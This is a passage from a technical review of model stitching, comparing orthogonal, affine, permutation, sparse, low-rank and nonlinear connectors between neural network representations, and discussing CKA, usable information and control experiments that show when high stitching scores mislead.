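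Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, made a broader comparison. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each of several pretrained image and text networks. They then fed each classifier the output of a different network, through a connector fitted directly to matching activations. The table gives the average accuracy on five of their nine datasets. They computed the linear connector in closed form and fitted the affine one by gradient descent.

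| Dataset | Intact | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| AG News (articles) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Orthogonal connectors had a higher average than linear ones on all nine datasets. They did better than affine connectors on four datasets, equally well on two and worse on three. The results varied widely between pairs of networks, so many of these differences are small compared with the spread.

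Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the networks differ mostly by an orthogonal map, but they first rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, which removes any stretching along the coordinate axes. Their experiment therefore supports only the claim that a rotation is enough after this rescaling.

The rescaling also makes the gap between the linear and affine columns puzzling. With all means at zero, the two families have the same least-squares solution, so if both fits minimised squared error, the difference must come from how they were fitted. Overfitting is a likely cause, because there were roughly as many examples as dimensions, and exact least squares then fits the noise in the examples as well as the signal. Gradient descent that stops early fits less of the noise, and an orthogonal map has too little freedom to fit it closely.

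Another of their connectors supports this explanation. It sets all the singular values of the least-squares matrix to 1, which removes the stretches and gives the nearest orthogonal matrix. In a second set of experiments, they scaled each activation vector to length 1 instead of standardising the coordinates. On MNIST, the least-squares connector then reached an accuracy of only 0.61, while its orthogonal version reached 0.90. Since removing the stretches helped, most of them were probably noise. With standardised coordinates, removing them did not always help, and on TREC it lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.57.

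In all these experiments, the receiver was a single linear classifier at the end of a network. Maiorca and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The receiver there was a whole decoder, which needs much more of the representation than a classifier does. They fitted connectors between 500-dimensional representations with 1,000 examples and concluded that autoencoders differ by more than an orthogonal map. The reconstruction errors support this only weakly. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.05 with an affine connector, 0.06 with an orthogonal one and 0.34 with none. On MNIST, both connectors gave 0.02.

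In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) similarly read the earlier literature as showing that orthogonal maps often suffice, but that no single class of transformation is clearly best for all representations.

Orthogonal maps have a practical advantage in that an algorithm can sometimes find them without paired activations. Because they preserve distances, the algorithm can search for the rotation that aligns the shapes of the two clouds of activations. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) does this for pairs of identical networks with 1,024 samples each. The stitched networks were about as accurate as those with a Procrustes connector fitted using all 1,024 correspondences. The experiment tested only orthogonal maps, so it doesn't show whether a larger family would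 have done better.

There is less evidence for language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits linear connectors between pairs of models from the same family, trained on the same data. The connectors did not recover the wider model's full performance. Part of the shortfall may come from the difference in width, since a linear map from a narrower model can reach only a lower-dimensional subspace of the wider model's activation space.

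Murphy and Brostow compared rotations with linear maps between language models, mapping directions instead of activations. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activation space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a Procrustes map and a linear map between two models' directions for 6,000 words. Then they used each map to carry over the directions for 300 other words and added these to the second model's activations. The rotation achieved 92% of the linear map's steering effect. They scaled every direction to a standard length before use, so differences in overall size could not affect the result. The 92% figure strongly suggests that unequal stretching plays a small part in how these models' outputs depend on their activations. But the experiment passed no text from one model into the other, so it doesn't show how well a stitched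 model would perform.

### When a connector works in only one direction

If an invertible affine map turns $A$ into $B$ exactly, its inverse turns $B$ back into $A$, but an affine map that discards a direction has no inverse. Suppose $A$ is the two-coordinate representation from before and $B$ is its first coordinate alone. An affine connector from $A$ to $B$ reaches an R² of 1 by ignoring the second coordinate. An affine connector from $B$ to $A$ can't reconstruct that coordinate, so its R² is 0.5. If $B$ is padded with zeros, an orthogonal connector with a scale factor gives an R² of 0.5 in both directions.

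An affine connector can fit better in one direction than in the other without one representation containing the other. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ share one coordinate and each also has a private coordinate unrelated to the other representation. All of these coordinates have variance 1, except that the shared one has variance 100 in $B$. A connector from $A$ to $B$ then explains about 99% of the variance in $B$, while one from $B$ to $A$ explains only 50% of the variance in $A$. Each representation lacks one direction of the other, but the direction missing from $A$ barely lowers R² because it accounts for only about 1% of the variance in $B$.

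For R², the two-way score of Almudévar and Ortega is

$$R^2(A, B) = \min\{R^2(A \to B),\ R^2(B \to A)\}.$$

In the stretching example, the score is −1 for orthogonal maps, 0.8 when a scale factor is allowed and 1 for affine maps. Enlarging the family can't lower this score either, since neither of the two numbers can fall.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) raises another objection, which taking the minimum does not address. A network's activations can vary in directions that have no effect on its own output. A connector can use those directions, so a stitched network may succeed with information that the front network never used. The same can happen in reverse, and then both scores, and so their minimum, would be high. An orthogonal connector can rotate such a direction to one the receiver is sensitive to, but only an affine or linear connector can magnify it relative to the others.

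### Why CKA behaves like an orthogonal connector with a scale factor

The formula for centred kernel alignment (CKA) contains the same singular values as the Procrustes solution. Its numerator $\lVert A^{\mathsf T}B \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared $\sigma_i$, while the numerator of $R^2_{\text{scaled}}$ is the square of their sum:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\lVert A^{\mathsf T}A \rVert_F \, \lVert B^{\mathsf T}B \rVert_F}, \qquad R^2_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \sigma_i\bigr)^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \, \lVert B \rVert_F^2}.$$

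Rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation, or swapping $A$ and $B$, changes neither score. In the stretching example, CKA is 0.78 and $R^2_{\text{scaled}}$ is 0.80.

CKA and $R^2_{\text{scaled}}$ can also differ more. If $A$ and $B$ each have two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and share only one of them, CKA is 0.5 and $R^2_{\text{scaled}}$ is 0.25. How closely the two agree in real networks therefore has to be measured. In fully connected networks, Almudévar and Ortega found a linear relation with an R² of 0.937. The figure was 0.912 for representational similarity analysis, which compares the rank order of the distances between inputs, but only 0.650 for SVCCA, which is based on correlations between the directions of highest variance. Almudévar and Ortega suspect that SVCCA scores lower because it drops all directions below a cut-off. They hypothesize that, in general,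 a similarity index follows the R² of whichever family of maps leaves the index unchanged, and they describe the indices as empirical proxies for that score.

A CKA of exactly 1 guarantees that some rotation with a scale factor turns one representation into the other, but it doesn't identify the rotation. For this reason, Csiszárik and colleagues reject CKA as an objective for fitting connectors. Rotating the output of a perfect connector wouldn't change its CKA with the target, but most rotations would make the output useless to the receiver.

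The scale factor may matter a lot in practice. Balogh and Jelasity compared ResNet-18 networks trained from different random weights, looking for the layer of one network most similar to a given layer of another. The most similar layer was the corresponding one in 96% of cases under CKA, but in 19% under the Procrustes distance, which is the squared error left after the best rotation without rescaling. Rotations affect neither measure, but the Procrustes distance depends on the size of the activations, so a layer with small activations can be the closest even if its geometry is quite different.

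## Permutation, sparse and low-rank connectors

Even an orthogonal connector can make every output channel a mixture of all the source channels. More restricted connectors test more specific claims. A permutation matrix only reorders the neurons (channels, for a 1x1 connector), so it works well only if single neurons in one network correspond to single neurons in the other. A sparse matrix, which is mostly zeros, lets each target neuron draw on a few source neurons. A low-rank matrix can mix neurons freely but passes on only a limited number of independent directions, so it tests how many directions the receiver needs.

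Every permutation is an orthogonal map and has full rank, so the permutations of 64 neurons and the matrices of rank 4 don't overlap. Finding out which family stitches better requires experiments.

### What a ReLU layer can absorb

Many image classifiers apply a ReLU after each linear layer, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$ too, and reordering the inputs reorders the outputs. If $P$ is a permutation matrix and $D$ a diagonal matrix with positive entries, then

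$$W_2 (PD)^{-1}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(PD\, W_1 x) = W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights before and after the ReLU. The two sides are networks with different activations that compute the same function, and a connector of the form $PD$ joins them without any loss.

A rotation doesn't have this property. Rotating by 45 degrees turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$. If a matrix $B$ could reproduce the effect of this rotation after the ReLU, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would fix its columns as $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 0.71)$, so $B$ would turn $(1, 1)$ into $(0.71, 1.41)$. But rotating $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, 1.41)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so no such $B$ exists.

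In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues prove that the matrices $PD$ are the only invertible matrices whose effect before a ReLU can be reproduced by a matrix after it. Suppose a matrix mixes $x_j$ and $x_k$ in one of its outputs. If we hold $x_j$ at a positive value and vary $x_k$, the mixture crosses zero, and the ReLU switches its response to $x_j$ on or off. A matrix applied after the ReLU always responds to a positive $x_j$ at the same rate, so it can't reproduce the switch. For a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, the only such matrices are permutations.

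This is consistent with the earlier argument that stretching a representation can be harmless, because that argument concerned only the linear layer after the cut. The layer before the cut ends in a ReLU, so it can't output the negative values that rotating its activations would usually produce.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights before one ReLU by either a random $PD$ matrix or a random orthogonal matrix, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The networks lost much less accuracy with the $PD$ matrix than with the orthogonal one.

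*Relative Representations* (2024) offers these symmetries as a theoretical explanation for why networks with different random initializations develop representations with similar structure. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that differences of the form $PD$ need not affect a network's function. Experiments are needed to determine whether separately trained networks differ only in this way.

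### A rotation by 45 degrees

Suppose the source has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and the target is the source rotated by 45 degrees. The two representations contain the same information, but their scores depend on the family of connectors.

| Family | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.41 |
| Permutation with positive rescaling | 0.50 |
| Rank 1 | 0.50 |
| Orthogonal | 1 |

The best permutation leaves the order unchanged. Each target coordinate is 0.71 times the matching source coordinate plus an unrelated part with variance 0.5, so the squared error per coordinate is $(1 - 0.71)^2 + 0.5 \approx 0.59$. Multiplying each source coordinate by 0.71 reduces the error to 0.5. The rank-1 connector also has an error of 0.5, because it reproduces one direction exactly and drops the other.

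The gap can be much larger with more neurons. For example, a rotation of 64 coordinates can make every target neuron an equally weighted mixture of all the source neurons. A permutation with rescaling then explains at most 1/64 of the variance, while an orthogonal connector explains all of it.

### Looking for partners neuron by neuron

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) provided early evidence on how far real networks are from being permutations of one another. They trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starts. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. They also fitted 1x1 connectors directly to the target activations with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero by adding a multiple of the sum of their absolute values to the loss.

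| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no partner correlated above 0.5 | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

Many neurons in the first layer had almost perfect counterparts, but most neurons in the last three layers had none. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same purpose. If one network represents faces with six neurons and the other with five, a permutation must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

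In the second layer, the connector used an average of 2.5 source neurons for each target neuron and was nearly as accurate as one without a penalty. In the first layer, a somewhat stronger penalty gave an average of 4.7 source neurons and a loss of 0.235. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers use a mixture of single-neuron codes and codes spread over a few neurons. The evidence is better for the first layer, because even the unpenalised connector explained only a modest part of the second. Its loss there was not far below the roughly 0.5 produced by the strongest penalties, which leave the connector with little to predict from.

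Li and colleagues couldn't fully explain the poor fits in the last three layers. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute them to poor local minima. However, squared error with an L1 penalty is a convex function of the matrix, so any local minimum is also a global one, and slow convergence is a likelier cause. In all five layers, a mild penalty of 0.0001 gave a lower loss than no penalty, for example 0.439 instead of 0.484 in the fifth. The unpenalised fit could have reached the same matrix, so unless it overfitted, it was still short of its minimum after 4,500 steps.

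*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) searched for small matching groups of neurons. It confirmed that almost no single neuron learns a similar representation in two networks, and found the same for small groups. However, Csiszárik and colleagues started their connectors from the closed-form least-squares solution, and their unrestricted connectors worked well at deep cuts too. The poor fits of 2015 are therefore not good evidence that deep layers in general are incompatible.

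### Sparse connectors in a stitched network

Li and colleagues never passed the mapped activations to a receiver, but Csiszárik and colleagues did, using Tiny-10, a small convolutional network with an average accuracy of 86.55% on CIFAR-10. They fitted L1-penalised connectors by direct matching and by soft-label matching (which they call task-loss matching), where the stitched network is trained to reproduce the second network's output probabilities. They varied the penalty strength from 0.0001 to 10,000, set all weights below 0.0001 to zero and averaged the results over five runs.

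The effect of sparsity depended on the training objective. With direct matching, relative accuracy dropped sharply once about 80–90% of the weights were zero. With soft-label matching, it fell much less steeply, and the connectors still produced a useful alignment at that sparsity.

These connectors were still much less restricted than permutations. Tiny-10's layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels. At 90% sparsity, a connector between 64-channel layers uses an average of 6.4 source neurons for each target neuron. A permutation uses one, which corresponds to a sparsity of 98.4%. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the relation between two representations is typically not "of a combinatorial nature", meaning that pairing neurons doesn't describe it well.

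The L1 penalty itself may cause some of the drop. It shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, so the receiver gets activations that are too small. Soft-label matching can partly counteract this because the shrinkage also worsens the outputs. Refitting the remaining weights without a penalty would show how much of the drop comes from sparsity alone.

### Stitching with permutations and rescaling

Godfrey and colleagues restricted the connector to the matrices $PD$ that commute with ReLU, and fitted it to the task. They stitched 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with an average accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10. At all but one of the ReLU layers, the stitched network's accuracy was within ten percentage points of the average of the two originals. Unrestricted 1x1 connectors did better still, so reordering and rescaling account for much, but not all, of the difference between these networks.

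The result is surprising because individual neurons correspond only loosely. Godfrey and colleagues scaled every channel to the same length and found the permutation that best fits the activations. The resulting similarity was 0.62 at an early ReLU layer and 0.44 at a later one, which by their formula correspond to average cosines of 0.71 and 0.38 between matched channels. A receiver can evidently work with a rough match between neurons. Godfrey and colleagues also fitted L1-penalised connectors and found that $PD$ connectors had low penalties for their degree of sparsity.

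Finding a good permutation is difficult because 64 neurons have about $10^{89}$ possible orders, and gradient descent can't jump from one order to another. Godfrey and colleagues therefore let $P$ be any matrix with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1 during training. After every training step, they set negative entries to zero and repeatedly rescaled the rows and columns to restore the sums. They also added a loss term that favoured matrices close to a permutation. After training, they replaced $P$ with the closest permutation.

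They then ran the training images through the hybrid once more to update the averages and variances stored in the receiver's batch normalisation layers, a step they call critical. The receiver was therefore not completely frozen, and some of the hybrid's accuracy may come from the new averages. Researchers who average the weights of two networks after reordering one of them face a similar problem. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that the averaged network can still perform badly after a good alignment because the two networks' activation statistics don't match.

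Penalties were much higher for ResNet20, especially in later layers, and generally lower for the wider ResNet18. Cuts inside a residual block did worse than cuts between blocks, even with an unrestricted 1x1 connector. This is probably because the path around the block bypasses the connector, so the receiver gets a mixture of translated and untranslated activations.

In vision transformers, $PD$ connectors had large penalties after every block. Godfrey and colleagues had expected this, because these blocks don't end in an activation function, and without one the neurons have no special status among the possible directions. Another experiment supports their explanation. They rotated the representations of ImageNet classifiers and counted the units that responded to a recognisable concept. The number fell as the rotation increased in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a version without the ReLU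 at the end of each block.

### How many directions does the receiver need?

If a rank-$k$ connector works, $k$ directions of the source at each position are enough for that receiver. If the receiver is just a linear classifier with ten classes, nine directions are enough whenever some linear connector works, because the output probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten scores, and nine numbers determine these differences. Earlier cuts have no such simple limit because the receiver is nonlinear and combines many positions.

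Csiszárik and colleagues tested ranks 4, 8 and 16 on Tiny-10, again comparing direct matching with soft-label matching. For direct matching, they first computed the ordinary least-squares connector $M$. They then kept the $k$ directions in which its output $AM$ varied most:

$$M_k = M V_k V_k^{\mathsf T},$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are those directions. This is the best rank-$k$ fit to the target activations. For soft-label matching, they wrote the connector as a product of two matrices with a bottleneck of $k$ numbers between them, and trained both.

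At equal rank, soft-label matching gave higher relative accuracy than fitting the connector to the activations, with similar results on ResNet-20. Variance was again a poor guide to what the receiver needs. If a rank-4 connector fitted to the activations fails, another connector of the same rank may still succeed.

How much a given rank restricts a connector also depends on the width of the layer. In the first two layers of Tiny-10, which have 16 channels, rank 16 is no restriction. In the last three, it removes three quarters of the directions. This may help explain why the comparison between low-rank and $PD$ connectors varied in the experiments of Godfrey and colleagues. In their small convolutional networks, which have at least 64 channels, low-rank connectors did significantly worse than $PD$ connectors, although even a rank-1 matrix has more continuously adjustable values (127 for 64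 channels, against 64 for $PD$). In the narrower ResNet20, $PD$ connectors consistently beat rank 1 between residual blocks, but only sometimes beat rank 2. Inside the blocks, they did worse than all the low-rank connectors.

### What a failure rules out

If a permutation fails and an orthogonal connector succeeds, the source contains the information the receiver needs, and the two differ only in how that information is spread over the neurons. Their features may still correspond one to one, because a feature may lie along a direction that combines several neurons.

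*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this possibility. It proves that if separately trained networks have learned the same output function, their inner representations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances. The error is zero if the later layers preserve all distances locally. The guarantee is probably weak for classifiers, because their later layers squeeze images of the same class together.

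Nelson and colleagues then apply independent component analysis to find directions along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. In theory, the representations then differ only in the order and signs of their components, again up to some error, and they report that the method removes much of the linear mismatch between real pretrained models. In the 45-degree example, it would recover the original axes if the two coordinates were independent and not normally distributed. A permutation with any necessary sign changes would then fit perfectly, although the complete connector would include a rotation.

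A permutation connector may also fail because the search missed the best permutation. In direct matching, a standard assignment algorithm finds the best permutation exactly. No comparable method exists for minimizing the loss of a deep receiver, so the penalties that Godfrey and colleagues measured for $PD$ connectors are upper limits on the penalties the best permutation would give.

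## When the connector can do the task itself: nonlinear maps and the limits of capacity

Every connector discussed so far computes an affine map or something more restricted. Nonlinear connectors can compute much more. They are usually small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate affine maps with a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. With enough capacity, an MLP can solve the task itself and pass the receiver an activation that leads to the right answer. The stitched network then scores well even if the two representations have little in common, so the score measures the connector rather than their compatibility. Bansal and colleagues warn of this under the heading "Stitching is not learning". They keep the connector linear and check it on an untrained front network, but neither precaution fully removes the problem.

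### A connector that classifies

Suppose that the cut comes just before the final layer of a ten-class image classifier, where each image has 512 activations. We run the training images through the second network and average the target activations over each class, which gives ten vectors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{10}$. The connector contains a small classifier with one hidden layer, which turns the source activations $x$ into ten probabilities $p_k(x)$. Its output is

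$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k(x)\, \mu_k .$$

If the small classifier is confident that an image shows a cat, the output is close to the average cat activation. The receiver will normally classify that average as a cat, so the hybrid is right whenever the small classifier is right. If the small classifier reaches 90% accuracy, so does the hybrid, and all the receiver does is turn ten fixed vectors into ten labels. (A deep receiver might misclassify an average, which need not resemble the activations of any real image. The connector can then use the activations of one correctly classified cat instead.)

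With 64 hidden units, this connector has about 39,000 parameters, while an affine map between the same layers has about 263,000. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a connector can do the task itself.

Explained variance (R²) would partly reveal that the connector is doing the task itself. Even with a perfect small classifier, the connector reproduces only the differences between class averages, not the variation within a class. But the later layers of a classifier represent images of the same class similarly, so R² could still be high there.

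A connector is less able to do the task itself when it is placed at an earlier layer. An MLP applied separately at each position, as a 1x1 convolution is, would have to classify the image from the activations at a single position. In the early layers of a convolutional network, these activations depend on only a small patch of the image.

### Label information and usable information

Almudévar and Ortega describe the role of capacity in terms of information. In the ordinary sense, a representation's information about the labels is how much seeing the representation reduces a perfect predictor's uncertainty about the label, no matter how hard that information is to extract. Their theorem on unrestricted connectors uses this definition and equates perfect stitching with the source containing all the target's label information.

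One direction of the theorem claims more than its proof shows. The proof shows only that when stitching is perfect, the source leaves no more uncertainty about the label than the target does. The source therefore has at least as much information about the label, but not necessarily the same information. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each representation is a single guess that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Passing on the source's guess unchanged gives the same loss as the intact network. Yet the target still adds information to the source, because the guesses are right about 99% of the time when they agree, and each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. The distinction disappears if the target determines the label exactly, since a source with at least as much information must then determine it too.

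Real connectors and predictors are limited, so Almudévar and Ortega turn to usable information. This counts only the reduction in uncertainty that a predictor from a given family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. Let $A$ be the source activations, $B$ the target activations and $Y$ the label. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $A$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family reaches, and the usable information is the difference this makes:

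$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f(Y \mid A)\bigr], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest cross-entropy without any representation.

For example, let $A$ consist of two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be whether they are equal. The coordinates determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it. But neither coordinate on its own is related to the label, and a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function, can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than guessing. The usable information is therefore zero for logistic regression, but one bit for a small MLP.

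Stitching concerns how much usable information the target would add once we already have the source. Almudévar and Ortega choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ that contains the receiver on its normal input, together with the receiver behind every connector in $\mathcal{S}$. They prove that

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid A) = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}(r, h) - \mathcal{L}(h \circ t)\bigr),$$

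where the loss is the cross-entropy. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. The penalty is thus a gap in usable information relative to one connector family and one receiver.

The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, in which every predictor reads either the source or the target, never both. The gap is therefore zero in the example with two independent guesses, even though the two together would predict the label better than either alone. The formula shows what the penalty measures but doesn't separate the connector's contribution from the front network's, so a small gap may mean that the representations are close or that the connectors are powerful.

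### Why a linear connector can route classes

Keeping the connector linear or affine does not solve the problem, because an affine map can do what the class-average connector does whenever the source already separates the classes well. Let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the centres of the $k$ classes in the source, and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ any points we choose in the receiver's input space. The centres are affinely independent if none of the differences $c_2 - c_1, \dots, c_k - c_1$ is a linear combination of the others. Put these differences in the columns of a matrix $C$ and the differences $d_2 - d_1, \dots, d_k - d_1$ in the columns of $D$. Then

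$$M = D\,C^{+}, \qquad b = d_1 - M c_1$$

gives $M c_i + b = d_i$ for every class, because $C^{+}C$ is the identity when the columns of $C$ are independent. An affine connector can thus send each centre wherever the receiver needs it. Ten centres require only nine dimensions, and ten random points in a space of 512 dimensions are affinely independent with probability 1.

Real activations scatter around their centres. An activation $c_i + \varepsilon$ ends up at $d_i + M\varepsilon$, so routing works if $M\varepsilon$ is small enough for the receiver to tolerate. High dimensions help, because $M$ removes any part of $\varepsilon$ that is perpendicular to all the differences between centres. Suppose that the 512 coordinates of each centre are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that each activation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. Two centres are then about 9.2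 apart. The noise has a typical length of 2.3, but the part in the nine dimensions spanned by the differences between centres has a typical length of only 0.3. Routing becomes difficult when the classes overlap, or when the centres are so close to being dependent that $M$ has to magnify small differences.

An orthogonal connector is less able to do this because it preserves the distances between centres. But the random centres in this example are all nearly the same distance apart, varying by about 3%. If the receiver's class averages are also roughly equally spaced, a rotation with a scale factor and a shift could nearly line up the two sets, so even a strict family of connectors may allow some routing.

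### Random noise in place of a front network

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, demonstrated this kind of routing without any front network. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector with as many numbers as the receiver's normal input, then added noise to it to make 6,000 training and 1,000 test examples. They trained a 1x1 connector, with batch normalisation before and after it, to make a frozen ResNet-18 that had learned to recognise handwritten digits assign each noise cluster to its class. With the connector, the ResNet-18 classified the noise at least as accurately as the intact network classified digits.

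They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 1,000 noise clusters. In another test, they put the early layers of an ImageNet classifier in front of a network that recognises ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. The connector had to assign each of ten ImageNet classes to a bird species. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the stitched networks put in the assigned class.

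| Cut before | Noise into ImageNet classifier | ImageNet images into birdsong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.77 | 15.40 |
| Block 2 | 4.11 | 19.00 |
| Block 3 | 96.59 | 25.00 |
| Block 4 | 100 | 46.20 |
| Block 5 | 100 | 75.60 |
| Final layer | 100 | 88.40 |
| *Intact receiver on its own task* | *76.13* | *77.98* |

The class-centre argument predicts the noise results at late cuts. The final layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 numbers, so 1,000 random centres are still affinely independent. Accuracy is higher than the intact network's because tight clusters are easier to tell apart than photographs.

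At earlier cuts the argument no longer guarantees success. Before the second block of the digit classifier, each example is a 7 × 7 grid with 64 channels. Ten class centres then comprise 490 channel vectors, and an affine map on 64 channels can place at most 65 of them freely. The connector worked there anyway, probably because any ten patterns the receiver could tell apart were enough. With the ImageNet classifier, noise failed at the first two cuts. Smith and colleagues think longer training might have helped, as they trained the connectors for only 20 passes through the data and did not tune the settings.

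They also found failures with VGG19, a convolutional network without residual connections. Results varied widely for receivers that had learned to classify colours. For the worst receiver, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the random start. A 1x1 connector therefore can't reliably route noise into every network at every depth.

To test whether stitching worked because the clusters were well separated, Smith and colleagues increased the noise around each centre. When they stitched before the third block of a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 99.7% at a noise level of 0.5 to 96.0% at 1.0. This drop supports their explanation, but it is small given that the larger noise is more than three times the spread of the centres' own coordinates. The clusters probably remained easy to separate because the points have so many coordinates.

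Penalising large weights did not prevent the routing of mismatched features. Smith and colleagues added an L1 penalty to the loss and stitched a network trained to recognise background colours to one trained to recognise digits, using images that contained both. With a penalty strength of 0.01, accuracy was at least 99.9% at every cut. With a strength of 0.1, it dropped to about 60% at one cut and 66% at another, but this penalty also interfered with stitching the colour network to itself, where accuracy dropped to 23% at one cut.

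In the noise experiments, the experimenters chose classes that were already well separated. In an ordinary stitching experiment, the front network has to separate the images itself, and an affine connector can't route classes that still overlap. The noise experiments therefore show that once a front network has separated the classes, a good score at a late cut adds almost no evidence that the two representations match. Smith and colleagues write that the connector and receiver together become a "complex but fixed probe". The experiments don't show that a linear connector can learn to classify photographs on its own.

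### What the control experiments rule out

When Bansal and colleagues used an untrained front network, the penalty was high at deep cuts but low at the earliest ones. The high penalty shows that their connector could not do the whole task at deep cuts from arbitrary image features. A low penalty at an early cut, however, is weak evidence about what a front network has learned, because even random early layers preserve enough of the image for a trained receiver to use.

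The untrained-network control doesn't rule out routing at deep cuts. Unlike an untrained network, a trained classifier sorts photographs by class in its deep layers. An affine connector can therefore route the trained network's classes and fail with the untrained network, even if the trained network's features have nothing else in common with the target's.

The result also does not carry over to other datasets. Smith and colleagues passed plain patches of colour through an untrained ResNet-18 and stitched it to a network that had learned to recognise grey digits. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every stitching point. With a smaller convolutional network, stitching an untrained front failed with the first set of random weights but succeeded with some others.

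Linear probes explain the successes. On the untrained ResNet-18, a probe identified the colours perfectly at every depth. It classified grey handwritten digits with 98% accuracy at the earliest cuts and 83% before the final layer. On data this easy, even random layers leave the classes separable, and a connector can use that separability.

Comparing the stitched network with a linear probe on the source is useful in ordinary experiments too. If the probe is as accurate as the stitched network, linearly separable classes in the source are enough to explain the score. If the stitched network is much more accurate, the receiver's layers must have contributed to its accuracy. The most informative cuts, if any exist, are therefore those where a probe still does badly and an untrained front network already has a high penalty.

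Probes raise a similar problem, since a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never solved. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reviews the debate and the responses to it, including Hewitt and Liang's (2019) control tasks. A control task assigns each word a random but fixed label. A probe that predicts these labels well must have memorised them, so its accuracy on the real task is convincing only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the control task.

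An experiment by Smith and colleagues can serve as a control task for stitching. They cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a connector, but shifted all the labels by one, so the connector had to make the receiver classify a 0 as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and so on. At late cuts, the hybrid was about as accurate with the shifted labels as the intact network was with the correct ones. At early cuts, it was less accurate. The two halves were compatible because they came from the same network, but a high score with the correct labels at a late cut would not have been evidence of this, since the connector could do about as well with the wrong labels.

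A smaller effect appeared without shifted labels. Smith and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, then tested it on images where each digit always had its own colour. The intact network classified 97.8% of these images correctly. When they stitched it to itself with a connector trained on images of the same kind, accuracy rose to 99.5%. The receiver normally takes the unchanged activations as input, so the gain must have come from training the connector, which probably learned to use the colours. So even a 1x1 connector can add to the network's ability, which would make a stitching penalty look smaller than it should.

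### The case for nonlinear connectors

Linear connectors can miss information that both networks have, so the danger of too much capacity is not a sufficient reason to forbid nonlinear ones. Suppose one network represents an object's orientation by the angle $\theta$, between −180 and 180 degrees, and another by the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. Each representation determines the other. But if all angles are equally common, the best affine connector has an R² of only 0.61 from the circle to the angle and 0.30 from the angle to the circle. An MLP could reach nearly 1 in both directions.

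Sutter and colleagues cite several recent studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. For such concepts, a linear connector's performance depends both on how much information the networks share and on whether they encode it in the same nonlinear way. An experimenter who wants to know only whether the information is present has good reason to use a richer family of maps.

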